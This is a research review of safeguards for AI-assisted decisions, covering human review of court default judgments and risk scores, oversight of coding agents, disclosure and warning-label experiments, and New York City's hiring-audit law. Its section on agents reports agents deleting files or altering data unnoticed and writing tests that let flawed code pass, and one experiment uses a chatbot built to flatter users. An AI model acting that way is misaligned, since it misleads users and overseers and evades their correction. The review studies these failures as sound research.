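The best recent evidence for human review comes from a task with long documents and clear rules. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, an American court may grant the other side a default judgment, which can lead to deductions from the person's wages. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people respond when a company sues them over a debt, so court staff may be the only ones to check the claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 judgments that the city's main trial court had granted to companies that buy old debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have been for a smaller amount, and 32% had errors the company should have had to fix first.

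Researchers built an assistant that uses a language model to check each legal requirement and links its answer to the relevant passage in the files. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half worked with the assistant and half without. The assistant raised accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, and reduced the time per requirement by 25.9%.

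Worledge and colleagues also measured how the assistant did alone, which allows a comparison of all three arrangements:

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
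| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The main gain of 5.3 points shows how much the assistant helped reviewers. Adding a reviewer improved on the assistant alone by about one point on average, which is the difference between the last two columns. The team did better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, which is encouraging given the earlier experiments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted some wrong advice on requirements that unaided students got right.

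Another limit is that only 11 of the 204 reviews involved the most important kind of defect, one serious enough to prevent a judgment. Unaided students rejected 73% of these and students with the assistant rejected 82%, a difference of one case. The result was clearer for the 18 claims that asked for too much money, of which students caught 61% without the assistant and 94% with it. Court staff have more experience than the students but less time, so the gains at a real court could be larger or smaller.

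College admissions officers showed more independence than most participants in laboratory experiments. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Applicants who happened to get the more favorable score were no more likely to be admitted, even when the two models disagreed widely, which suggests that officers did not simply follow the scores.

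The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background, none of which the models used, and no rule tied their decisions to the score. This is good evidence that experienced staff can resist an arbitrary number when they have other information. It can't show that they corrected errors, because nobody can say which applicants a college should have admitted. An officer who ignored the score completely would have produced the same result, and the university would then have had no reason to pay for the models.

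### Judges who override risk scores

Many American judges see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, but they often depart from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges in one city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the low-risk defendants it would have released and 54% of the high-risk defendants it would have detained, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

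These overrides are hard to assess because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers therefore estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release and had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than it on both accuracy and fairness.

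All the judges could see information that the algorithm didn't use, but they used it differently. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on factors such as drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others put more weight on demographics, including race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the share of other defendants they released fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The two groups had similar political leanings and years of experience, although the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could hardly have identified the good reviewers from their résumés and would have had to measure their decisions.

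Other research on judges gives little sign of automation bias. In the first randomized field trial of a risk score, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but seeing it did not significantly change their error rates. In Virginia, judges relied less on a sentencing score over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such scores have so far had modest effects at most, and that fears of over-reliance lack support. But these findings offer little support for human review as a safeguard, because frequent overrides that are no better than random would also fail to make decisions more accurate.

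Overrides can increase or reduce discrimination. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommendation tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Lee and colleagues report that judges in Kentucky who departed from a recommended default were more likely to set harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. But at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who screened calls about possible neglect or abuse narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The gap would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, and the workers reduced it to 9%.

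Allowing reviewers to override an AI therefore does not guarantee either fair or biased decisions. To find out which it is getting, an agency has to compare overrides across groups, as an auditor would.

### Supervising software agents

A caseworker reviews a finished recommendation, but a software agent plans a task and carries out many steps itself, so its supervisor has to decide when to look as well as what to look for. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use agents to write software. Much of the developers' oversight took place before there was any output to review. They set limits before the agent started and worked out a plan with it, then watched it work and reviewed the result.

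The developers had trouble reviewing code they hadn't written, and some treated passing the automated tests as a guarantee of correct code. That saves time, but Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on changes that passed their tests and still didn't work. If the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task could affect both the code and the tests. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and interviews can't measure how many mistakes the developers missed. But these developers knew the tools unusually well, so other users probably find the work harder.

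Human review may come too late to correct an AI agent's mistakes. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that an agent can alter data or delete files before anyone notices that it has misunderstood its goal. A supervisor needs to understand what the agent can do, see what it is doing and be able to stop it in time. Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share this responsibility instead of leaving it to the user. Green similarly complains that governments expect individual reviewers to make up for decisions made elsewhere.

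### Which cases reach a reviewer

When people don't have time to check every output, an organization has to choose which ones they review. Two common rules are to review the outputs the system is least certain about and those on which several versions of it disagree. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how both can go wrong. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight setups that differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. Human coders had already labeled the questions, and each setup matched their labels between 68% and 70% of the time.

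Yorke then applied one rule to all eight setups, sending an output to a person if the model's score for it fell below 0.99. The rule would have sent 0.9% of outputs to a reviewer in one setup and 41.0% in another, so two agencies could use the same model and the same written policy, yet one would need about 45 times as many reviewers as the other. Some setups also produced the score before the model had finished reasoning, so it didn't always measure confidence in the final answer.

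Disagreement among the setups worked no better as a warning sign. All eight gave the same label to about three-quarters of the questions, and in 191 cases this shared label differed from the human one. If the human labels are correct, the main setup made about 365 errors, and a perfect reviewer who saw only the questions the setups disagreed on would have left more than half of those errors uncorrected. Leaving out the disputed questions also raised the main setup's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers, so an organization could do this to make its system look better.

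A rule that selects uncertain cases for review would miss the cleaner's claim, because the benefits system is confident about her income and another version that reads the same payroll records would give the same figure. To find mistakes that the system makes with high confidence, the agency also has to send reviewers a random sample of the claims that the system rates as easy.

### What reviewers need

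Reviewers most obviously need time. Staff at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on a case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had granted every one, including six with defects that should have led to denial. The unaided law students, who had up to ten minutes, rejected most of the claims with such defects. They also had a checklist and fresh training, so time alone can't explain the difference.

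Giving reviewers more time won't fix a badly designed task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that gave them a reason to look at a particular answer, such as concentrating on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. But Yorke's results show that a reviewer who looks only at borderline cases will miss errors the AI makes confidently.

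Reviewers also need information that the system lacked, and they have to use it well. The participants in Zurich had only the facts the model had already used, and their adjustments made the predictions worse. The best judges had more information than the algorithm and beat it, but their weaker colleagues could see the same additional facts, so access is not enough. An agency would do better to decide in advance which facts justify an override, such as a payslip that contradicts the system's total, and to tell caseworkers afterwards whether their overrides were right.

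Formal authority to override a recommendation means little if reviewers are penalized for using it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that a decision-maker is penalized for departing from. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice, for example, can expect more blame if something goes wrong than a judge who followed it. Evidence from bail hearings is consistent with this. Albright compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because judges would be blamed less for a mistake. The child welfare workers in Pennsylvania were more willing to depart from wrong scores than from correct ones, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval, so a modest obstacle doesn't necessarily stop good reviewers.

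Finally, errors have to be common enough for a reviewer to notice them without rejecting too much good work. In the default judgment study, only six of the 204 reviews involved a real defect in the record of who had owned the debt. Unaided students caught three of these and wrongly rejected the record in about 22 other cases. Two other requirements had no defects, so every rejection on those grounds was a mistake. The assistant reduced wrong rejections.

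Most experiments avoid this problem by including many errors. Every mark the Greek teachers saw was wrong, and so were more than half of the scored emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Caseworkers who see one error in a hundred claims may do much worse, but these experiments can't show how much worse. An agency could find out by adding claims with known errors to its caseworkers' ordinary workload and counting how many they catch.

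## Experiments on disclosure, explanations and assurance labels

Researchers can count the errors that human reviewers correct, but studies of disclosure and assurance labels usually measure how people feel about an AI system, or about whoever uses it, once they know more. Most results from these studies therefore concern trust rather than trustworthiness, although a few experiments also recorded what people did next or whether their decisions were right.

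### The cost of admitting AI use

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, report 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust in people and organizations. Across tasks ranging from writing and analysis to art, participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who didn't. Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025) gives some of the figures. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

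Making the disclosure mandatory rather than voluntary made no difference, so a legal duty probably wouldn't remove the loss of trust. Gentler wording didn't prevent it either, even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it. People who liked technology and thought AI accurate reacted less strongly but still lost some trust.

Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use. Disclosure is therefore safer for anyone likely to be caught, but a designer who says nothing and is never found out keeps her clients' trust. A disclosure duty that nobody checks would penalize the people who obey it. Schilke and Reimann suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a mandatory policy if the organization enforces it strictly.

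Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) examines why disclosing AI use lowers trust. In its main experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some then learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. The average trust score was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the disclosure group would trust the director less than a random person from the other group about 63% of the time.

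Participants who saw the disclosure found the director's way of working less typical. That made him seem less committed to his job and less authentic, which lowered their trust. If trust falls because AI use seems unusual, the effect should shrink as AI use becomes common, but Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether this will happen.

Most of these experiments concern a person who uses AI as a tool, and a benefits agency might not face the same reaction. However, *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated* (2025), an advertising experiment with 304 people, found that disclosure lowered trust in both the advertisement and the organization behind it. It also found a smaller, separate way in which disclosure raised trust.

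### How much detail readers want

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information about AI use reassures people, using news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. Participants read four articles in each of three sessions, the first without any disclosure. In the other two, one group saw a single line about AI use above each article, while the other saw a longer statement that listed what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

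Readers rated each article for fairness, accuracy and lack of bias. They could also spend a token to see its source, and after each session they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in all articles, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
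| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed statement significantly lowered trust in lifestyle articles but hardly affected trust in political ones. The single line did not lower trust scores. For political articles, the detailed statement raised source-checking from 37% to 54%. Subscriptions fell most, to 22%, when the detailed statement said that AI had written most of the article.

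These results come from only 34 people. Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 but excluded six who had missed or ignored a disclosure in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. That left 16 people in the one-line group and 18 in the other, so the 22% who would subscribe were four readers. Because the session without disclosure always came first, tiredness or practice may also explain some of the changes in later sessions, though this problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups.

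Of the 34 readers, 22 preferred the detailed version, even though it had reduced trust in the outlets more than the one-line version had. Most of those who preferred one line suggested a short notice that people could expand for more detail. A benefits agency could do something similar by putting the income figure at the top of the refusal letter and a description of the system on the next page.

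### Whether lower trust is a mistake

A fall in trust is a failure only if the system or its user deserved that trust. Everyone in the warehouse experiment read the same dismissal letter, so the disclosure revealed no fault in the text. But participants were judging the director, and they could reasonably think less of a director who leaves such a letter to ChatGPT.

An accurate response is easier to define for news. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 participants, in which the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage points whether the story was true or false. The label made readers more cautious without helping them tell true stories from false ones. Their caution might still be justified if AI-written stories contain more mistakes on average, but finding out would require checking the stories themselves.

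Some of the distrust seems to come from readers wrongly assuming that AI did all the work. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on social media labels, cites research by Altay and Gilardi that links this assumption to skepticism about AI-labeled headlines. Readers who assume this trust an article too little if a journalist wrote it and used AI only to tidy the prose. The paper also cites evidence that labels about a post's potential harm discourage people from sharing misinformation more effectively than labels that only identify the post as AI-made. A warning about a specific problem is more useful to people than a statement about who or what produced the text.

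Even a specific and accurate warning may not protect people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with the added statement that this could harm relationships and well-being.

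The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, which was warranted because the chatbot was flattering them. But these warnings did not reliably make people less convinced that they were in the right, or more willing to apologize or change. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer a false sense of protection.

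The experiment shows that lower trust doesn't guarantee lower influence, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit from the warnings. Under the strongest warning, people's sense of being in the right was 0.09 standard deviations lower, and the margin of error allows for a drop of up to 0.20, which would be at least as large as the effect on trust.

The cleaner in the housing example benefits from distrust only if it leads her to check the income figure in her refusal letter. The newspaper experiment offers some hope that disclosure prompts people to check, although readers cited interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking sources.

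### Explanations for reviewers

Unlike a claimant, a caseworker needs an explanation to decide whether to override the system. A good explanation should make her override it more often when it is wrong and less often when it is right. The EDPS warned that a clear explanation can instead make a flawed system seem credible, and two experiments support that concern.

ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes a study that Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin led and published with Schoeffer and Kühl. An AI system predicted from short online biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and participants could override the prediction. Some participants saw an explanation that highlighted words relevant to the job, while others saw one that highlighted words related to gender.

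Participants overrode the system 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender. These overrides were no more accurate, and people who saw either explanation were no more accurate than people who saw none. People who saw job-related words often assumed that the system had no gender bias and overrode it less often, even when it might have been biased. The explanations changed how much people distrusted the system but didn't show them which predictions were wrong. Since review reduces errors only if most overrides are correct, a reviewer who overrides more often but no more accurately may add errors.

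The other experiment tested the kind of fluent written explanations that language models produce. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 new ideas. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written explanation. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to choose what it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection.

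Evaluators followed recommendations more often when they came with written explanations, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendations alone. They were more likely to follow an explanation that was persuasive and consistent across the criteria, which suggests that they treated coherence as a sign of correctness. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the explanations made evaluators reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

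Accounts of this experiment disagree about whether explained recommendations helped. Lane and colleagues' abstract says that people made better decisions with AI recommendations, explained or not, than on their own. An August 2026 summary by the technology company Okoone says that the explanations removed this improvement and suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person checks a persuasive recommendation and rightly rejects it. In both accounts, adding an explanation brought no improvement over the recommendation alone. According to Okoone, a decision counted as correct if it matched the judgment of four experts, so the experiment can't show which ideas would have succeeded.

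The evaluators were ready to accept rejections, much as the Greek teachers were reluctant to correct harsh marks from AI. Both findings raise the worry that people could be wrongly refused benefits.

Explanations can still help reviewers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites research on how they can reduce over-reliance. The Los Angeles court assistant, which linked each answer to a passage in the case file, made law students more accurate. The students could check those passages, whereas a persuasive paragraph gives a reviewer little to check. In the cleaner's case, a list of the payments the system had added up would help a caseworker more than a sensible-sounding paragraph about the income limit.

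### Certificates, privacy assurances and human involvement

A certificate can reassure people who don't understand a system, provided they care that somebody has checked it. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing €10,000 of inherited money through an online bank. Each participant was given one of four advisers. Three were automated: one had no assurance, one had been certified as unbiased by a reliable agency, and one had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified for every possible input. The fourth was a certified human adviser.

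Such a proof could guarantee, for example, that the adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. It is much stronger evidence than a test, which covers only some possible clients. Yet the level of assurance had almost no effect on participants' trust or on how dependable they thought the adviser was. Learning later whether their investment had succeeded or failed affected their trust far more.

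The paper's title suggests that verification might still affect how much people invest, but the evidence is weak. The abstract reports a higher median investment with the verified adviser only as a descriptive difference, and the amounts it gives exceed the €10,000 that participants had.

Of the earlier studies that Tausch and colleagues review, some found that labels, including AI certificates, had no effect, while others found that seals on shopping websites increased trust. One proposed reason is that a label raises trust in a system people doubt but adds nothing once they consider it trustworthy enough. People may also overestimate how much certificates affect them. In survey data, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. The 74% of people who told the University of Melbourne and KPMG that independent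 assurance would increase their trust may likewise be describing what they think they should want.

Telling people that a human is involved has not reliably reassured them either. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, it didn't prevent the loss of trust, and the detailed newspaper disclosure lowered trust in some articles despite mentioning human review. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that learning about AI use tended to affect people more than reassurances about why or how an outlet used it, or whether humans had checked the result.

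But these studies mostly compare a disclosure with saying nothing about AI. An agency that must disclose its system anyway needs a comparison with a bare notice that AI was involved. A statement about human review could earn more trust than that notice even if it doesn't restore all the trust lost through disclosure.

There is much less evidence about privacy assurances. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the outlet said it had used them to protect somebody's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave a simple disclaimer. The images still lowered trust in the outlet compared with photographs. This shows that a privacy-related reason for using AI can soften people's reaction, but it doesn't show that people trust a system more when it protects their data.

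### Comparing safeguards directly

Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman's *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022) came closer to a direct comparison by varying the safeguards in otherwise similar scenarios. Americans read up to 30 short descriptions of companies' decisions about advertisements, music, online videos, hiring and insurance claims. The descriptions could also differ in the outcome and the information the program had used. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate by moving a slider from −100 to +100, with the numbers hidden.

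Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022) used the same scale for government decisions about road repairs, policing, school funding, health services and parole. The table shows how much each arrangement changed the rating compared with only telling people that a computer program made the decision. The company figures are ranges because four separate surveys included safeguards.

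| What respondents read | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|
| People can appeal to a review board | +1 to +8 | Not tested |
| An outside firm audits the decisions for bias every year | −3 to +3 | Not tested |
| The organization hired a professional to oversee the decision | −6 to 0 | +11 |
| The organization did an impact assessment | −7 to −2 | Not tested |
| No notice and no oversight | Not tested | −23 |

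For companies, the appeal scored highest in two of the four surveys and was significantly better than notice in both. In the other two, the audit scored slightly higher than the appeal, but neither differed significantly from notice. The appeal mattered most to the legitimacy of bad outcomes, which averaged −4 in the survey without safeguards and +18 when the person could appeal. Ratings of good outcomes barely changed. The effect of an audit was small and changed direction between surveys.

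The appeal and the overseer both involve people, but only the appeal is clearly human review, because a board can look at one person's case and change the result. "A professional" who oversees the decision might read every file or none, and respondents may have suspected that the professional would read none. These results suggest that people value being able to reach someone who can change a decision more than knowing that someone oversees it.

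No safeguard made up for basing a decision on an unacceptable reason. In the surveys that included safeguards, learning that a company's program had partly used race lowered the rating by 40 to 44 points, and offering an appeal made no significant difference, on average, to ratings of race-based decisions. Martin and Waldman therefore argue for limits on what information such programs may use, instead of more procedures.

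In the government study, hiring an overseer raised legitimacy by 11 points, which conflicts with the company study's finding. The increase was largest for parole, at 19 points, and too small to distinguish from chance for road repairs. The results may differ because every government scenario stated how often the system was wrong, so respondents could see why an overseer might be useful. People may also expect different things from governments and companies. The two studies recruited different people and offered them different alternatives, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

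Waldman and Martin also varied where the data came from, which is the closest either study comes to testing a privacy protection. Ratings of automated decisions fell by 8 points when the program used people's online browsing data instead of data collected for that decision. This drop was statistically significant, although the paper's introduction says that privacy issues made no difference to legitimacy. For decisions made by humans, the drop was 23 points.

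All these ratings measure perceived legitimacy among paid online participants who were not a representative sample. None of the experiments described here compares human review, audits, disclosure and privacy protection by how many errors or how much harm each prevents. The experiments on explanations did measure accuracy, but they compared ways of informing a reviewer. A fair test of audits would be particularly difficult because a repair made after an audit changes the system for everyone, so researchers would need to compare many agencies rather than groups of claimants within one agency.

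In the government study, each additional ten percentage points of wrong decisions lowered the rating by about 11 points, almost exactly as much as an overseer raised it. Between error rates of 10% and 20%, the rating fell by about 18 points, so an overseer would offset roughly six percentage points of errors in that range. Repairing the double counting in the housing example would remove two percentage points. If people weighed errors in the same way at the agency's lower error rate, the agency could gain more legitimacy by hiring an overseer who corrected nothing than by repairing the double counting.

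## Audit laws in operation

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to mandate such audits of commercial algorithms. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether hiring has become fairer. But researchers and state auditors have examined what employers published and how the city responded, and they found three separate ways an audit law can fail.

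### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend job applicants, or employees who are up for promotion. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use such a tool only if:

- an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year;
- the employer has published a summary of the results on its website, with the date it started using the tool;
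- the employer has told applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess.

An employer that breaks these rules risks a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law is unclear on whether the city would also count each tool or applicant separately.

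The notice must let applicants request a different selection process, but according to Wright and colleagues, the employer doesn't have to grant the request unless another law requires it, as disability law sometimes does. Nobody has to audit the human alternative either, so an applicant who gets the choice can't compare the two processes.

The audit itself consists mainly of impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. The auditor calculates them for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The city's rule includes an example with 2,571 applicants in 14 combined groups, five of which are:

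| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool selected 95 of 226 Black men, or 42.0%. White men had the highest rate, at 52.2%, so the ratio of the Black men's rate to theirs was about 0.81. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal test of discrimination.

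Only the Native American women fall below 0.8 in the example, and if the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These 17 women make up 0.7%, so an auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8. The exception is statistically reasonable because such a small group provides little evidence, but it tends to exclude the same groups repeatedly. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

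Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers don't have to take any particular action, whatever the audit results. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but somebody has to bring a case under them.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

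The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rule, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, if two companies use the same software to score résumés, one that gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs an audit, while one that weights them equally does not.

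Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, trace this narrow definition partly to lobbying. They read public comments on the draft rule and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted the words kept, and the city kept them. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by giving people more say in its decisions or by claiming that it does.

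In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They counted only 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might have posted the report where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many should, so they can't calculate a compliance rate, which is worse than finding a low one. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants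 or warehouses.

A longer search had similar results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, although the law wouldn't cover all of that software.

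At least one company has changed its practice because of the law. It told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but, to comply, does not use them for jobs in New York. This spares applicants there any bias in the tools without fixing the tools themselves.

### A narrow measure

An employer can comply fully with the law without learning whether its tool chooses good employees. Software that picked applicants at random would have excellent impact ratios because it would select every group at about the same rate, but it would reject many of the best candidates. Auditors may use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and DCWP has set no requirements for such data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number function had generated the applicants' scores, so the ratios did not measure the tool's behavior.

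The measure for tools that give scores can also miss unequal outcomes, because the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score of the whole sample, while employers set their own cutoffs. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. If the company then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and these are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the audit would not show this.

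The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and it lets employers pool their data. A bank could publish an audit based mostly on how other companies used the tool for other kinds of jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it.

Missing data can matter more than any of this. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people assessed. In several audits, the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change a result. If a is the number of applicants known to belong to a group, s is the number of those who were selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

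The city's example includes 250 applicants whose backgrounds are unknown. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would fall to 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and rise to 1.27 if it had selected them all. Neither extreme is likely. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if the unknown applicants were all counted as rejected members of the group being measured. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, 28% of the ratios fell below 0.8.

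The published results look very different depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one below 0.8 in 53% of audits. An audit can easily contain 20 or more ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the second count. The samples also differ. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone, so an auditor who checked only for sex bias would have missed them all.

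Because the most-selected group sets the standard, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. This happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the standard.

Published audits may also be the favorable ones. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio. Local Law 144 doesn't penalize it, but a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination suit, which might cost far more than the fine for not publishing. A duty to publish therefore discourages the most informative audits unless someone checks compliance.

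### Enforcement that waits for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

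No court has ruled on these 17 possible breaches. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that they concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main figures.

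The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so even a flawless review would have missed every employer that broke the law in the simplest way, by publishing nothing.

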